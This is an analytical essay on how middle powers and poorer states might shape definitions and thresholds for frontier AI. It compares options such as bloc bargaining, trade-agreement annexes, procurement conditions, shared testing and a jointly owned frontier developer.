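Chatham House describes four strategies for middle powers: specialise in one part of the AI supply chain, align with a superpower, share resources with other countries, or hedge between suppliers. It argues that countries that share resources can buy computing power, fund research and negotiate with developers on a scale they can't manage alone, and that a superpower finds it harder to isolate or coerce any one of them. Chatham House thinks sharing works best when the members face common threats, trust each other and can keep everyone to the agreed position. Small groups, such as the Nordic or Gulf states, may meet these conditions more easily than the EU.

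Leicht and Chatham House both favour joint negotiation, and Chatham House accepts that the EU will not lead at the frontier and still depends heavily on American cloud companies. Both want middle powers to control something that others need. The best example is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. They disagree mainly about whether to use such leverage to influence the rules for frontier models, and Chatham House's chapter deals more with gaining autonomy than with changing thresholds.

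Tran makes the more ambitious claim that some states between the two powers can shape the rules as brokers. Since nobody can fully inspect a frontier model, governments have to rely on audits, certificates and disclosure. The United States and China don't trust each other's assurances, so a third country with respected institutions could check claims for both and translate between their rules. Tran finds three versions of this:

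- South Korea delays and hedges. It won American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories.
- Singapore works with each power on selected subjects and offers audit methods compatible with several sets of rules.
- India reframes the subject. At the 2023 G20 summit it moved discussion from security towards development and inclusion.

The theory is plausible, but these cases are weak evidence of influence over frontier definitions. The Korean waivers concerned chip equipment, and by mid-2025 Washington was signalling that it might revoke them. India changed the language of summits but not any company's threshold. Tran gives no example of the United States and China both accepting a Singaporean audit of a frontier model, which would be the real test. Tran also says the paper doesn't offer a full causal theory. Brokerage requires laboratories, skilled diplomats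 or a place in the supply chain, so the strategy is feasible for South Korea but not for Malawi.

### Aligning with one power or bargaining as a bloc

An aligned country commits itself to American or Chinese AI in return for access, investment or security. It also takes on its partner's definitions. The United Arab Emirates offered capital, energy and a useful location, and became the first foreign partner in the American Stargate data-centre project. Chatham House warns that the junior partner may have to adopt the superpower's standards, loses access to the rival's technology and has little protection if the superpower's priorities change. It recommends putting the terms in writing and keeping enough skilled people at home to evaluate the imported systems. A low-income state can also align, but it has less to offer and will usually get worse terms.

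A bloc can do better if companies need its market. The EU, which wrote its own compute threshold, is the clearest case. But a bloc needs discipline, because each member can gain by making a separate deal. Leicht discusses a plan by Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations. He describes it as middle powers threatening to sabotage critical digital infrastructure to force American concessions. He thinks the plan is honest about how much pressure real influence would take, but that it would collapse because any member could profit by leaving. A bloc that requests test results needs far less from its members, so it is much more likely to hold together.

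Poorer countries have the most to gain from pooling their bargaining power, because each has so little alone. But if they do, larger neighbours may set the priorities. In the Pacific, even research into what countries want has depended on outside money. Australia's foreign ministry engaged UTS, an Australian university, to consult about 200 people on AI priorities for the Pacific and Southeast Asia (UTS, 2025).

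### Market access and procurement

Any government can set conditions for selling AI in its country. Huxiu reports that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines all blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, because people used it to make deepfakes. Together the three countries have over 400 million people, a large enough market to matter to a company. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, asked for an 18-month delay to Vietnam's AI law, but the law took effect two days later, on 1 March 2026. *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (Kashyap, 2026) reports that systems already in use have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health care, education and finance.

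The main risk is American retaliation. *How the United States Used Tariff Deals to Weaken Tech Regulation*, an investigation by Rudnitzki, Pradipta and colleagues (2026), found digital trade clauses in American deals or frameworks with at least ten countries by the end of 2025. Indonesia agreed to address "barriers affecting digital trade" when it negotiated the US tariff on its goods down from 32% to 19%. Brazil signed no deal, but its AI bill lost momentum after the United States imposed tariffs. CCIA, which had listed the bill among its priorities for the US government, denies any direct link between the agreements and delays in regulation. Other countries have given way on digital taxes. Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy, records that in 2025 Canada dropped a 3% digital services tax to keep its talks with Washington going, and India removed a 6% levy on online advertising.

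Some of these commitments could affect frontier thresholds directly. South Korea, Thailand, Malaysia and Cambodia promised not to discriminate against American digital services. Burcu Kilic of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, told Rudnitzki and colleagues that a law on search engines could break such a promise because in practice it would apply only to American companies. The same argument would apply to South Korea's compute threshold, since the developers it can reach for now are foreign and mostly American. But Malaysia's agreement has a footnote preserving its right to regulate in the public interest, and nobody has yet tested in court what "discriminate" means. The threat is also weaker because the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs in February 2026.

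Procurement carries less risk, because a customer can ask for evidence without passing a law. A health ministry could refuse to buy a medical assistant unless the supplier provided safety results in the local language and promised to report serious failures. This works for a large buyer, such as the British or Japanese government, but a small ministry might receive no bids. Chatham House's suggestion that partner countries use the same procurement standards therefore matters more for poor states. Such conditions change what a supplier has to show one customer, but they would change its thresholds only if enough customers asked for the same thing.

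### Rules in trade agreements

The Lowy Institute argues that trade agreements can make AI rules binding where summits have failed. A government that breaks a trade agreement may lose access to a market, while ignoring a summit declaration has few consequences. Huxiu's version uses the 2020 digital economy agreement between Singapore and Australia as its model, because it combines cooperation on AI with enforceable rules on data.

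The most important new case is in Southeast Asia, where the 11 members of ASEAN, the region's main political and economic grouping, signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement on 14 November 2026. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, reports that it is legally binding, has common rules on AI and takes effect 180 days after signing, in mid-May 2027. Members that are ready can go ahead with a project while others join later. That helps Singapore move quickly, but Laos may join arrangements after Singapore has already settled the details.

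In 2025, ITU expected ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) to require shared AI testbeds and common safeguards for "high-impact" models. If it does, eleven countries with no frontier developer will have written their own definition of a high-impact model. ASEAN had not published the text by the day after the signing, according to 蕃新聞's *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026). Singapore's trade ministry has said the agreement also covers source code protection, as Anas (2026) reported when the negotiations ended in May. Depending on the wording, this protection could make it harder for a regulator to inspect a model.

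Earlier agreements give reason for caution. Kushe and Mugdha (2025), in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, support this route but cite a World Trade Organization finding that only 2% of regional trade and digital economy agreements had explicit provisions on AI. Most of those provisions committed the parties only to making an effort. Khorana and Mahate (2026), in *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space*, examined 16 agreements with rules relevant to AI and scored each rule for prominence, place in the treaty and how firmly it bound the parties.

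| Subject | Agreements with a provision, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Moving data across borders | 16 |
| Data privacy | 12 |
| Where companies must keep data and computers | 7 |
| Access to government data | 4 |
| Domestic data infrastructure | 1 |

All five subjects concern data, and none is a dangerous capability or a level of acceptable risk. So these treaties show that trade law can include rules relevant to AI, but not that it has ever included a definition for frontier AI.

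A wealthy country without a frontier developer can still write the template for other countries' agreements. *Norm Entrepreneurship in Digital Trade*, a comparison of 12 agreements from 2019 to 2023, identifies Singapore as the main source of new provisions, including those on AI, though most of them are not binding. Poorer countries have had little part in this. Khorana and Mahate find that about three-quarters of the world's countries belong to none of the 16 agreements they examine and that Mauritius is the only African party. They consider it rational for a small state to stay out, since it may prefer to use its few negotiators to seek market access for its exports. The Digital Cooperation Organization's *Model Digital Economy Agreement with Commentary* (2026) could save such a state some drafting, but the state would again be starting from a text that others wrote.

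Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN* (2026) summarises a paper in which the law professor Han-Wei Liu disputes Southeast Asia's reputation as a "rule-taker" that simply copies others. Liu finds that ASEAN's voluntary guides largely match those of bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO, while national laws differ a good deal. The region has therefore borrowed its common principles and kept its independence mainly in how each country applies them.

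American trade deals now restrict this route too. IELP Blog's *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* (2026) reports that Malaysia and Cambodia must consult the United States before they enter a new digital trade agreement with a country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests", and that Indonesia must "communicate" with it. The United States can terminate its deal with Guatemala if Guatemala signs an agreement with "certain countries". The concern is mainly China, so these clauses probably don't threaten ASEAN's own agreement. But they would make it risky for the four countries to join a treaty that compared Chinese and American risk categories.

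Kushe and Mugdha have the most useful proposal for changing a definition. The treaties they propose would define terms such as "high-risk AI system" in an annex, review the definitions on a schedule and let a joint committee amend them. Members would also warn each other of AI safety incidents and, except in emergencies, of new export controls on chips. The committee would give every member a part in revising the definitions. Its effect on developers would depend on how much the members buy from them, and a small country would still need someone qualified to send to the meetings.

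### Testing, open-weight models and a joint developer

Shared testing is cheap by comparison. If twenty countries each paid $100,000 a year, the $2 million would employ twenty testers at $60,000 each and leave $800,000 for computing. The testers could examine open-weight models immediately, and the countries could offer developers of closed models one set of tests that all twenty governments would accept. Singapore has already built a testing toolkit, AI Verify, which the Lowy Institute's *Which way ASEAN's AI governance approach* describes as part of Singapore's effort to stay compatible with rules elsewhere. A published finding that safeguards fail in Kiswahili puts pressure on a company's threshold decision, even though it doesn't give the testers the right to choose the acceptable level of risk. Tran expects authority to move towards whoever checks the claims. Britain can build this capacity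 alone, but most African countries would have to share it, and any group of countries would still need developers to give its testers access to closed models.

Open-weight models protect a country against losing access, since nobody can withdraw a file it has already downloaded. Running them still costs money. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 13 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus more memory for users' conversations. A rich country can afford thousands of such sets, and a poor one perhaps a few for its most important services. Chatham House thinks these models make hedging easier, because a government can adapt several of them to its own language. Leicht objects that open-weight models are usually behind the frontier and that their developers may stop releasing them. Both points are sound. A country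 that downloads a model can choose the safeguards on its own systems, but this gives it no influence over the definitions that govern the next model.

A joint frontier developer would give its owners some influence over the definitions, because they would write its safety framework. In an interview with Reed recorded in June 2026, Leicht made an educated guess that it would cost about $500 billion over four years, rising by roughly $100 billion for every six months of delay. He has in mind the European countries, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea. An average of $125 billion a year would be under 0.4% of their combined GDP, but at least eight times Malawi's GDP.

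Leicht estimates that, besides money, the project would need about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and, at least at first, American AI systems to write its code. The US government could withhold both, or retaliate in trade, intelligence or defence. The project would also have no obvious way to earn the money back. Leicht considers the project the only complete protection against losing access to the frontier, but he doesn't expect it to happen.

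### Which options could change a definition

| Option | Wealthy middle power | Low-income state | Could it change a definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align with one power | Can trade capital, energy or technology for access | Has little to trade | No; it adopts the partner's |
| Bargain as a bloc | Can lead one | Gains most from pooling, but larger members may set the agenda | Yes, if companies need the bloc's market |
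| Market access | Some leverage, but open to retaliation | Almost none alone | Yes, for a large market |
| Procurement | Can demand evidence from suppliers | Needs to buy jointly | Only if many buyers ask for the same thing |
| Trade agreements | Can write the template | Usually joins a text that others wrote | Yes, through a shared annex, but no frontier case yet |
| Shared testing | Can build an institute alone | Needs a regional one | Indirectly, by challenging a developer's findings |
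| Open-weight models | Can run and adapt them widely | Can run a few | No; they soften a loss of access |
| Joint frontier developer | Affordable on paper | Out of reach | Yes, for its own models |

Most of the options that could change a definition require a large market, a lot of money or many countries acting together, so they favour rich states. When Japan or South Korea negotiates access to American models, it could also ask for early warnings and a part in reviewing thresholds, in exchange for the memory chips, machinery or research it supplies. That would use some of the leverage that Leicht wants to save for access, but a warning clause is a much smaller request than a veto over a product.

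A country like Malawi will gain more by spending on its own defences than by seeking influence over thresholds. But supporting a treaty annex that others have drafted takes only a few officials' time, and a shared annex is the one option in the table that might let a small country vote on the definition itself.
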